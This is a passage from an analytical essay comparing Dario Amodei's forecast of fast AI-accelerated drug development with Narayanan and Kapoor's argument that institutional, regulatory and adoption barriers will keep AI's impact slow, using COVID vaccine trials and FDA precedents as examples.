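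That argument works better for discoveries than for treatments. If a drug takes 87 months (more than seven years) to reach patients after its design is finished, a period of 5 to 10 years allows one round of drugs at most. Amodei expects to need "a few tries" and assumes about a year per drug, which would allow five to ten rounds. A year per drug, like his later estimate of one-year trials, seems plausible only for drugs with strong effects that appear quickly.

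His main example is the COVID-19 vaccines. He says approval took nine months, roughly the time from Moderna's first human dose to its authorization, and arguably should have taken about two. But Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart and started counting cases two weeks after the second, so a two-month process would have left about two weeks to see whether the vaccine worked. Regulators would have had to accept much weaker evidence or let researchers infect volunteers on purpose. Either might have been the right choice during a pandemic, but people would still have had to make that decision.

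Amodei also expects AI to find ways around the slow stages over time. A science-only AI could pursue some of these, such as cell experiments that replace animal tests. It couldn't help set up new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy around trials, which he also suggests.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect much slower change. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*: "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". In a later guide to the essay, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they divide the path from invention to impact into four stages, each with its own speed limits: developers improve the models, developers turn them into products, users learn to work with them, and organizations and laws adapt. They do not base their forecast on AI running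 out of new abilities.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that better AI won't overcome the barriers in the later stages, even if AI learns to improve itself. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay causes. In May 2026, they repeated in *AI as Normal Technology* that new products, changed workflows and regulation all come between a new ability and its economic effect.

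Their argument implies a delay that the four calculations leave out. The figures in the tables are for a case in which grid operators, drug companies and regulators already use the AI well. If a company takes four years to adopt the AI, a drug that enters trials today will go through much of its development without it.

The barriers are not completely fixed, though. Evidence about bone density changed what the FDA would accept, and ICH's rules now let some companies skip a two-year rat study. In both cases, analysis removed a long wait, but only because an institution agreed to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies better to how quickly institutions agree than to how much time is eventually saved.

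They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, the time lost to the restriction is probably near the low end of the range, because an unrestricted AI would gain little from talking to reluctant landowners. The fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is some evidence against this prediction, though giving up part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller commitment than signing over a field for 30 years.

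Amodei replies that new drugs, unlike many other technologies, generally reach patients once they exist. This is a good argument, but the neglected osteoporosis drugs are an exception that counts against it.
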